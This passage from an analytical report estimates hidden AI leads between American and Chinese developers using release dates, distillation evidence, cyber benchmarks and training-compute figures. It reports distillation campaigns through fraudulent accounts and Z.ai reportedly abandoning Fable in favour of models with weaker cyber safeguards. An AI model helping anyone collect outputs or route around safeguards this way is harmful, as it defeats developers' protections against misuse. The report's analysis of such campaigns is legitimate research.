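The earlier correction still gives the right answer, since adding $h_L$ to the measured lead and subtracting $h_F$ leaves $h_L + d$. But the independent-follower formula can't be used to predict the effect of a change in Alder's release policy. Under that formula, releasing three months sooner would lengthen Alder's measured lead by three months and leave the true lead unchanged. If Birch learns from Alder's released models, the measured lead would instead stay the same and the true lead would shrink by three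 months.

By the same reasoning, a 30-day government review that delays only the release does not reduce an American leader's true lead over an independent follower, and it adds 30 days to the leader's true lead over a fully dependent one. Customers wait 30 days longer in both cases.

### A follower that can also get there alone

Few serious developers would wait forever for a rival's release. Suppose Birch would reach the capability by itself at month $a$. It gets there by whichever route is faster:

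$$\text{true lead} = \min(a,\; h_L + d)$$

$$\text{measured lead} = \min(a - h_L,\; d) + h_F$$

In the table, Birch would arrive independently at month 9, $d$ is four months, and Birch has no holding period. The last column gives the measured lead if Birch learned nothing from Alder.

| Alder's holding period | Birch's arrival by learning from the release | Birch's arrival alone | True lead | Measured lead | Measured lead if Birch learned nothing |
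|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 5 | Month 9 | 5 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 months | Month 8 | Month 9 | 8 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | Month 11 | Month 9 | 9 months | 2 months | 2 months |

When Alder's holding period rises from one month to four, its true lead grows from five months to eight, but an analyst who has only release dates would see no change. In this example, a measured lead of four months is compatible with any true lead from four to nine months.

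The measured lead starts to fall once Alder holds its model back for more than five months, because Birch can then match it sooner by working alone than by waiting for the release. Each further month of delay shortens the measured lead by a month, while the true lead stays at nine months. A growing release lag at the leader can therefore make the follower appear to catch up only if the follower no longer waits for the leader's releases or never waited for them.

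Partial dependence gives results in between. Suppose Birch needs nine months of work, and Alder's release doubles Birch's speed on the remaining work. If Alder releases after one month, Birch does the remaining eight months of work in four and finishes at month 5. If Alder releases after four or seven months, Birch finishes at month 6.5 or 8, respectively. Each month that Alder waits adds half a month to its true lead and takes half a month off its measured lead.

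Commey treats the same problem with random arrival times. Each route to a substitute, such as theft, distillation or independent development, has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, and the actor gets the capability when the first route succeeds. The rates of the routes add together. To take invented figures, if independent development alone would take 18 months on average and distillation alone 12, an actor pursuing both would need only 7.2 months on average. Closing off distillation would lengthen that actor's average wait to 18 months, but it would barely delay an actor that was going to steal the weights next month. Commey concludes that withholding a model "delays only the actors that lack other routes".

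The model also shows how much a defender's head start depends on those routes. In the baseline, selected defenders take 4.8 months on average to deploy protection, and sophisticated adversaries take about a year to find a substitute. Defenders with a one-year window then have about a 70% chance of finishing first. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, that chance falls to 11% with the same window.

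Commey's model keeps each rate constant, but outsiders cannot distill a model until they have access to it, so their chance of succeeding by distillation jumps at release. The rates are also assumptions. Commey lists the time that sophisticated actors need to obtain a substitute among the quantities that nobody has measured, and warns that this time is not the same as the gap between release dates.

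### What American developers and agencies report

The most detailed accounts of distillation come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese developer MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

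| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted, at least | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Followers used Claude for more than training on its answers. Anthropic reports that Z.ai also used Claude to judge its own models' outputs and filter training data, and that Alibaba used it to build practice environments and study model designs. These uses could speed up a follower's research even if it never trained its models directly on Claude's answers.

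When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax had a use for newer models, so it is better evidence than the totals of whether followers wait for releases. It also shows how quickly the learning can start, but not how long MiniMax then needed to match the new model, which is what $d$ measures.

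Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. If they did, a test run through a follower's own service might measure the leader's model. Anthropic does not claim this happened with any benchmark, but the risk is a good reason for testers to prefer downloaded weights.

OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, called Kimi K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September the company had accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

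The US government made a more specific claim when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and says that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

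Moonshot had little time to train K3 on Fable 5's answers. Because of the June shutdown, customers could use Fable 5 for only about 18 of the 37 days between its release and K3's launch. Moonshot might have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but it could not have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model around them. Anthropic's September account also fits poorly with the government's claim. In it, Anthropic describes Moonshot's relayed requests as going mostly to the older Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it mentions is Z.ai's. Moonshot could still have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, a practice Anthropic documents for other developers.

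The agencies' evidence on DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1. The list can't be right as written, though it may cover later updates to V3.

### The replies

None of the three developers had responded publicly to Anthropic's first accusations, made in February, when TechInformed published its report. Alibaba has disputed a different American claim, that it is a Chinese military company, saying the claim has "no basis in fact or law". eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that rebuttal beside the distillation charge, so readers could easily mistake it for a reply to both.

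China's Ministry of Commerce responded by flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The second point is true of distillation in general, since Anthropic itself says that frontier developers routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones. But it does not rebut the charge of collecting a competitor's outputs through false accounts.

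Outside researchers raised better objections. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that several pointed to the lack of evidence for the July claims, and some to K3's own technical innovations. CyberScoop noted that Kratsios had not explained how the government knew. Anthropic's later report gave much more detail, including account numbers and the purposes of the requests. That makes it hard to doubt that the campaigns happened, but Anthropic still holds the underlying records and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

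### How much distillation helps

The number of exchanges doesn't show how many months a follower saved. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it added that, in its own research, distillation brought large gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gave no figures for those gains and did not say how its test models compared with K3. That comparison matters because a model nearly as good as its teacher has less to learn from it than a weak model does.

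scaling01, an outside analyst with no access to the companies' records, thinks that distillation accounts for some part of the Chinese gains but that nobody knows how much. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers' measured progress has been faster than American developers' since about August to October 2025, which could mark the start of large-scale distillation. scaling01 does not consider this a good estimate. Chinese developers may also have worked harder on the skills that the index tests, and the comparison looks only at the two Chinese developers that improved fastest.

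A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that distilled models perform comparably to the original on selected benchmarks but do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave GLM-5.1's cyber abilities as an example. If Lebovic is right, GLM-5.1's developer, Z.ai, was adding something of its own, because a model trained only to imitate another's answers should not often surpass it.

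Z.ai's next models are better evidence that a follower can gain a lot from its own training. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2, which used the same base model, scored 24.4%. Z.ai attributed the gain to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

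Anthropic says this practice was not entirely independent. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Z.ai allegedly wrote hacking challenges from public data, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Both accounts could be accurate, since practice and borrowed solutions can contribute to the same gain. An outsider who sees only the jump from 24% to 54% can't tell how much each contributed.

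### Kimi K3's weak cyber results

If followers depend on released models, they should lag further behind in abilities that the leaders keep from the public. Cyberattack capability is a natural test, because Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available and put strong cyber safeguards on Fable 5.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on two cyber tasks. The first was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the hardest stage, which is gaining the ability to run any code on the target. The leading American models did this for about 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 did it for none.

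The second test was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse here than on general benchmarks. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Claude's safeguards block such requests. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the tests measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have copied.

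Z.ai's experience gives this explanation some support. Anthropic reports that Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up after the safeguards degraded its attempts, and switched to Opus 4.6 and the other American model because it judged their safeguards weaker. If so, Z.ai evidently thought that access mattered.

But Anthropic's own research counts against this explanation. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help produce dangerous cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about cyberattacks, because general reasoning carries over. If that effect is large, K3 should have gained cyber skill from Claude's ordinary coding answers, and the missing hacking answers would matter less.

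An ordinary lag may be enough to explain K3's scores. On the ECI, K3 was at the level American models had reached in February and early March. The big jumps in American cyber ability came in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A follower about five months behind in everything would not yet have made those jumps in July, so it would have scored far below the newest American models whether or not their developers had restricted access to them.

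A comparison with GLM-5.2 gives a rough estimate of K3's cyber lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI found the same on its short tasks. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both of the institutes' July tests, scoring 32% against 24% on ExploitBench and completing 17 steps against 11 on the network. If K3 was at least as good as Opus 4.6, its cyber lag was at most 5.3 months, about the same as its general lag. This estimate is loose because it combines results from different tests, and because UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 with the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks. Still, it suggests that a fairly normal time lag produced the huge difference in scores.

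CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyber, so there is no sign that it was especially weak in cyber. Moonshot may simply have cared less about hacking than Z.ai did.

Running the February and March American models on ExploitBench, with safeguards off, would help settle the question. If K3 matched them, no separate explanation would be needed. If it scored well below them, the reason could be restricted access or a lack of cyber training at Moonshot.

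### GLM-5.3 and a capability that Anthropic withheld

Mythos Preview never had a general release, so a follower that depended entirely on one would never have matched the model. Yet in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could, like Mythos Preview, build complete attacks by itself (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They also report that partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 software weaknesses. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview.

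"Like" covers a fairly wide range here. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put it slightly ahead of the newer Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but far behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leaders.

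GLM-5.3 shows that a follower can approach a withheld capability without access to the withheld model, but Z.ai may not have worked independently. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, with similar cyber ability, on 23 April, and according to the US agencies' advisory, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by the middle of the year. A follower that learns from released models can start catching up when any developer releases the capability, so $h_L$ in the formulas should be the effective lag of all the developers ahead. Anthropic's decision to withhold its own model adds nothing to that lag after a rival has released an equivalent.

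GLM-5.3 is also a rare documented case of a Chinese developer holding back a finished model. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to run safety tests and strengthen controls.

### Testing whether followers track releases

If followers depend on released models, the time from the leader's release to the follower's arrival should stay about the same even when the leader holds a model longer before release. If followers work independently, the time from the leader's internal date to the follower's arrival should stay about the same. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs at least two capabilities that leaders held for clearly different lengths of time before release. Two cyber matches from 2026 nearly meet this requirement.

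| | Opus 4.6 level, reached by GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview level, approached by GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First known date inside the leader | 24 January, an outside tester | 24 February, staff |
| First general release at that level | 5 February, Opus 4.6 | 23 April, GPT-5.5 |
| Follower's release or announcement | 16 June | 14 August |
| Days from first general release | 131 | 113 |
| Days from first known internal date | 143 | 171 |

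The wait between the first internal date and the first general release was 46 days longer in the second case. Z.ai's lag behind the internal date was 28 days longer, which is 61% of the extra wait. That share would be 100% if Z.ai depended fully on the leader's released models and 0% if it were independent of them, so judging by these dates, Z.ai looks partly dependent.

However, the figure changes far too much with the assumed dates to be usable. If Anthropic's staff had Opus 4.6 from 1 January, the 61% falls to 22%. If GLM-5.3 is dated from the planned release of its weights, the figure rises to 91%. Neither Z.ai date shows when the company's staff had the model, and the second match is only approximate. A dozen such pairs with known internal dates might give a usable answer, but developers have not published those dates.

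Even when a follower's release dates clearly track the leader's, the follower may not have learned from the leader's models. It may have finished a model by itself and then, for publicity, timed the launch to answer a rival's. The follower's internal dates would show which happened, because it has no reason to change them for marketing.

The crackdown on distillation is a different kind of test because it should lengthen $d$ without changing when leaders release their models. In July the United States threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions. The September advisory urged American developers to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Anthropic has banned accounts, begun to summarise its models' reasoning, and started requiring some suspicious users to prove their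 identity.

In the example with independent arrival at month 9, suppose Alder holds its model for one month and a crackdown raises $d$ from four months to seven. The true lead grows from five months to eight, and the measured lead from four to seven. If $d$ rises further, to ten months, Birch arrives independently at month 9 instead of copying, so the measured lead grows only to eight months. A crackdown can lengthen the lead by at most the time that copying was saving Birch, which is four months in this example.

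Chinese developers that depend heavily on distillation should therefore fall further behind over the next few releases, as Ahmed predicted in November, warning of a gap of up to nine months. But export controls on chips, which Ahmed also blames, could have the same effect. Comparing Chinese developers with one another would be more informative. If those that relied most on American models slow down more than others with similar access to chips, lost access to those models is the likelier reason.

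## What training compute can show about hidden leads

Every measured lead is based on release dates, so a useful check would use something that happens before a release and is hard to hide. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, looks like a good candidate. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and the chips need power, cooling and buildings. In Abilene, Texas, land clearing for OpenAI's data centre had begun by 31 May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That was 27 months before customers first got access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained there.

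Epoch AI uses satellite images to date data center construction and checks its capacity estimates for each site against permits and company statements. According to its *AI data centers*, the tracker covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Outsiders can therefore track much of the hardware, though less than half of it.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

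If a developer publishes the size of its model and of the training data, the estimate is one multiplication. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterwards:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which makes 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K2 has a trillion parameters in total, so using that total for $N$ would make the result 31 times too high.

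DeepSeek says its V4 Pro model has 49 billion active parameters, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists more than 32 trillion training tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that gives at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and rates the figure "likely".

Closed developers seldom publish either number. Outsiders can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of top speed the chips actually reach. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at full speed the chips would have done 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that training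 GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies a utilisation of about a third.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its real compute. Such an estimate also can't be used to check a benchmark-based lead, because it is based on the same benchmark scores.

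### From a compute ratio to months

The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which means that it doubles every 5.2 months. If $g$ is the yearly growth factor, then the time it takes to get from the follower's compute to the leader's is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(C_L / C_F)}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 6.8 times the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that difference equals 1.19 years (ln 6.8 / ln 5), or 14.3 months. The growth rate has a 90% interval of four to six times a year, which gives a range of 12.8 to 16.6 months. This range does not include the uncertainty in GPT-5's compute, which Epoch AI labels "speculative". If GPT-5's true compute were half the estimate, the 14.3-month result would fall by 5.2 months.

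The 14.3-month gap in compute is not yet comparable with a lead measured on benchmarks, because it leaves out the 8.5 months between the releases of GPT-5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If GPT-5 lay on OpenAI's growth trend, OpenAI passed V4 Pro's level of compute 14.3 months before GPT-5, so DeepSeek was 22.8 months behind in compute when it released V4 Pro.

Even that is too short, because GPT-5 was a small model for its release date. OpenAI had already used more than twice V4 Pro's compute on GPT-4, which it released 37 months before V4 Pro. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag at eight months from benchmarks, and the tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of two months.

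### Estimates for late 2026

Epoch AI's May data include no training compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any update must rely on partial information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, but declined to discuss its size or design (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). The chips were Nvidia Grace Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

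Each of those chips has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. At GPT-4's utilisation, 100,000 of the newer chips would do about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The 90 days is a guess based on GPT-4's training run, and a run twice as long would double the total.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives 104 billion active parameters, but the amount of training data is unknown. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2, training K3 took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it used 32 trillion, as DeepSeek did, training took 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4.

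On these assumptions, Astra used 33 to 67 times as much compute as K3, a gap of 26 to 31 months. K3 came out seven weeks before Astra, so the lag at K3's release was about 24 to 30 months. K3's benchmark lag in July was about five months on the ECI and less than two on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag estimated from compute could easily be wrong by six months, but no plausible assumption about training time or data brings it close to five months.

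Growth over time is a little more informative than the level, because a constant error in the method cancels out. By the same two guesses, Moonshot's compute grew between three and seven times from K2 to K3, in almost exactly a year. That is consistent with the fivefold growth at the frontier, so it doesn't show Moonshot gaining or losing ground on compute. DeepSeek did lose ground, because it used only 2.9 times as much compute for V4 Pro as for V3, its model from 16 months earlier, while frontier compute would have grown more than eightfold in that time.

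### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

DeepSeek V4 Pro used less than half of GPT-4's training compute but is far more capable. Other pairs of models in Epoch AI's data look just as odd.

| More compute | Less compute | Ratio | Distance at 5× a year | Which performs better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | 6 months | V4 Pro, by a wide margin |
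| GPT-5 (August 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 6.8 | 14 months | About level, on CAISI's tests |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.6 | 15 months | GPT-5, by 2.6 ECI points |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 86 | 33 months | K2.5, by 0.8 ECI points |

The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, like the one for GPT-5. But if it is even roughly right, then measured by compute alone, OpenAI would have been more than a year behind xAI in the summer of 2025, which few if any people believed at the time.

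Better algorithms explain much of this. Epoch AI estimates that they make training about three times as efficient every year, with a range of two to six. At the central rate, one operation in April 2026 did as much as about 30 in March 2023, so V4 Pro had the equivalent of 14 times GPT-4's compute. The low and high rates give multiples of four and 120, so the estimate is imprecise. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain for K3 over K2, which is a year older, and this fits within Epoch AI's annual range.

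Average algorithmic progress does not fully explain how V4 Pro matched GPT-5. Over 8.5 months, it should have cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.2, but GPT-5's estimated training compute was 6.8 times V4 Pro's. That leaves a factor of about three unexplained. DeepSeek may be more efficient than OpenAI, or it may have saved compute by distilling American models. The estimate of GPT-5's compute could also be too high, or CAISI's tests could overstate V4 Pro's ability. The ratio of two uncertain compute figures can't show which of these explanations is right.

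Later training stages also matter, but the formula based on parameters and data leaves them out. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in different fields and then distilled them into a single model. A count of pretraining tokens includes none of that work.

DeepSeek's models show how much a developer can improve its models after pretraining. V3, released in December 2024, used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and had an ECI of 133.1. V3.2, released eleven months later, used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and had an ECI of 146.5. At the frontier's usual rates, compute grows by that much in less than two months, but a 13.4-point gain in ECI takes more than eleven. An analyst who tracked only DeepSeek's compute would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

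Reasoning models also use compute to work through a problem at length before they answer. A company can therefore raise a model's benchmark score by letting it think for longer, without changing its training. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't infer the training compute of models such as o1 and o3 from their scores.

Training compute figures usually cover only the final training run. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although an older Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly below the 6.6 × 10²⁵ in its later data for GPT-5. Including experiments, OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The smaller final run reflected a choice about where to use the chips, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs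 with GPT-6. OpenAI did return to larger runs, and described Astra as its largest ever.

### Limiting a holding period with a cluster's opening date

Compute is more useful for limiting how long a developer can have held a model. A company can't finish training before it has the chips. If a cluster comes online on date $s$, the shortest plausible run lasts $T$, and the developer releases the model on date $r$, then

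$$\text{maximum holding period} = r - (s + T)$$

$T$ has to be the shortest plausible training time, because a typical time would give a typical holding period rather than the maximum. An older Epoch AI report assumed training runs of two to nine months. Training times have been growing by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI calculates that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

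Astra is a good test because both the site and the rough number of chips are public. Epoch AI judges that the first building at Abilene was fully operational around 26 September 2025, with about 50,000 Grace Blackwell chips. The second followed around 24 December, doubling the total to about 100,000, and the third and fourth opened around 23 May 2026. OpenAI said it used "more than" 100,000 chips. That is about the capacity of the first two buildings, so it is unclear whether the run had to wait for the others. The table gives the maximum holding period before the first customers got Astra on 3 September.

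| Start of the run | 60 days of training | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025, two buildings | 193 days | 163 days | 73 days |
| 23 May 2026, four buildings | 43 days | 13 days | Not possible |

OpenAI's August test results show that the holding period was at least 27 days, so a 90-day run could not have started on 23 May. With the December start and a 90-day run, the holding period was between 27 and 163 days, or about one to five and a half months.

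This range is wide, and OpenAI's own statements give a tighter limit for Astra. OpenAI was still training Astra in July, when it paused some of that work. If the released model includes any of the July training, OpenAI held the finished version for no more than about nine weeks. Companies don't usually publish such details, but satellite photos of their buildings are available whether or not they do.

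The 163-day maximum may also be too low. OpenAI could have started the run with the first building's chips in September 2025 and added the second building's as they arrived, which Epoch AI considers feasible with some engineering effort. The run could then have ended soon after 24 December, which would raise the maximum to over eight months. Brockman would not say whether Astra had a new pretraining run. If OpenAI built it on an older base model, some of its abilities could predate the cluster.

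The opening dates are uncertain too. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that four of Abilene's buildings were operating, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. It has since concluded that only two were, with 255,000. An analyst who used the April estimate would have set the earliest possible start date for a 200,000-chip run at least a month too early.

Other errors make the maximum too high. New chips rarely work perfectly at first, and Brockman agreed when his interviewer suggested that early trouble with Nvidia's latest hardware had slowed the release of very large models.

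xAI gives no dates for when its staff get a model, which makes it a useful second case. Its Colossus 1 data centre reached 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September 2024, and it released Grok 3, which it trained there, 24 weeks later. A 90-day run would allow a holding period of up to 78 days.

An estimate of the model's training compute can tighten this limit. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At one-third utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take 161 days to do this, leaving only a week before release. At one-half utilisation, they would take 107 days, leaving two months. This reasoning is partly circular, though, because Epoch AI used the training time and hardware to estimate the compute.

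The equation for the true lead requires both developers' holding periods, but this method mostly gives the leader's. Nobody has published a comparable opening date for the clusters that Moonshot or DeepSeek used. A cluster's opening date is also least useful for small models, because the developer may have owned enough chips for years.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined.

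| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years, and at that rate it was about three months ahead of Anthropic's. Two months later, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, which was probably better than anything OpenAI had released by then. Someone using chip counts to guess which company had the strongest hidden model would have guessed wrong. Anthropic has since been catching up in spending, which is growing fourfold a year compared with OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

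The explorer has no figures for Chinese developers, so a comparison between the countries has to use data centres and chip production. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. The world's largest known data centre had about that capacity in August 2024, 27 months earlier. Abilene now has more than twelve times Horinger's capacity but uses less than five times as much power, because Huawei's chips perform much less computation per watt.

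Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon by making more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even a hundredfold increase in its output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory should grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period.

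Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. American export policy could therefore change these developers' supply of computing power faster than Huawei can. The Council estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would add more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

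### When compute and benchmarks disagree

The best Chinese models are two or three years behind the best American models in training compute, but a few months behind on benchmarks. This mismatch is weak evidence that American companies have something much better in private, because their additional chips have other known uses. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

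GPT-5 shows how an outsider could wrongly infer from training compute that a developer has a very large hidden model. During 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled, but GPT-5's final training run was smaller than its predecessor's. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training, and that taking the time to scale it up further would have delayed the release in a competitive market.

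Capacity figures do show that a developer could easily train a model without releasing it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's data centre near Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. OpenAI's whole stock of chips at the end of 2025 could in principle have completed DeepSeek V4 Pro's training run in about five hours. A large unreleased model would use barely any of a company's total compute. The very largest runs are more constrained, because a developer has to take chips away from other work. Transformer quotes Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, as saying that it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half of its chips for three months on one run.

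The same constraint applies more strongly to a hidden Chinese model. A training run the size of the 90-day estimate for Astra would occupy all of Horinger for about nine months. A Chinese developer could do it, perhaps with chips at several sites, but it would be a major commitment. Compute therefore gives some reason to doubt that a Chinese company is secretly ahead by training on Astra's scale, but much less reason to doubt that one could take the lead with better methods on fewer chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot already need far less compute than American developers to reach similar capability.

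For Chinese developers, training compute provides almost no way to detect the shorter holds that usually determine whether a measured lead is right. Even if Moonshot used 32 trillion tokens, K3's pretraining would have taken only about 70 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiencies of Abilene and Horinger, those chips would draw between 8 and 21 megawatts, compared with 824 at Abilene. Moonshot could have run them in part of an ordinary data centre, and satellite images would look the same whether it finished K3 in March or July.

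## Dating capabilities through access to unreleased models

The most direct way to keep release lags out of a measured lead is to date capabilities from internal test results instead of releases. Someone who can see a developer's results can find the day its staff first had a model that reached a given score. If both developers' dates come from internal results, the gap between the dates is the true lead, apart from any errors in matching the scores.

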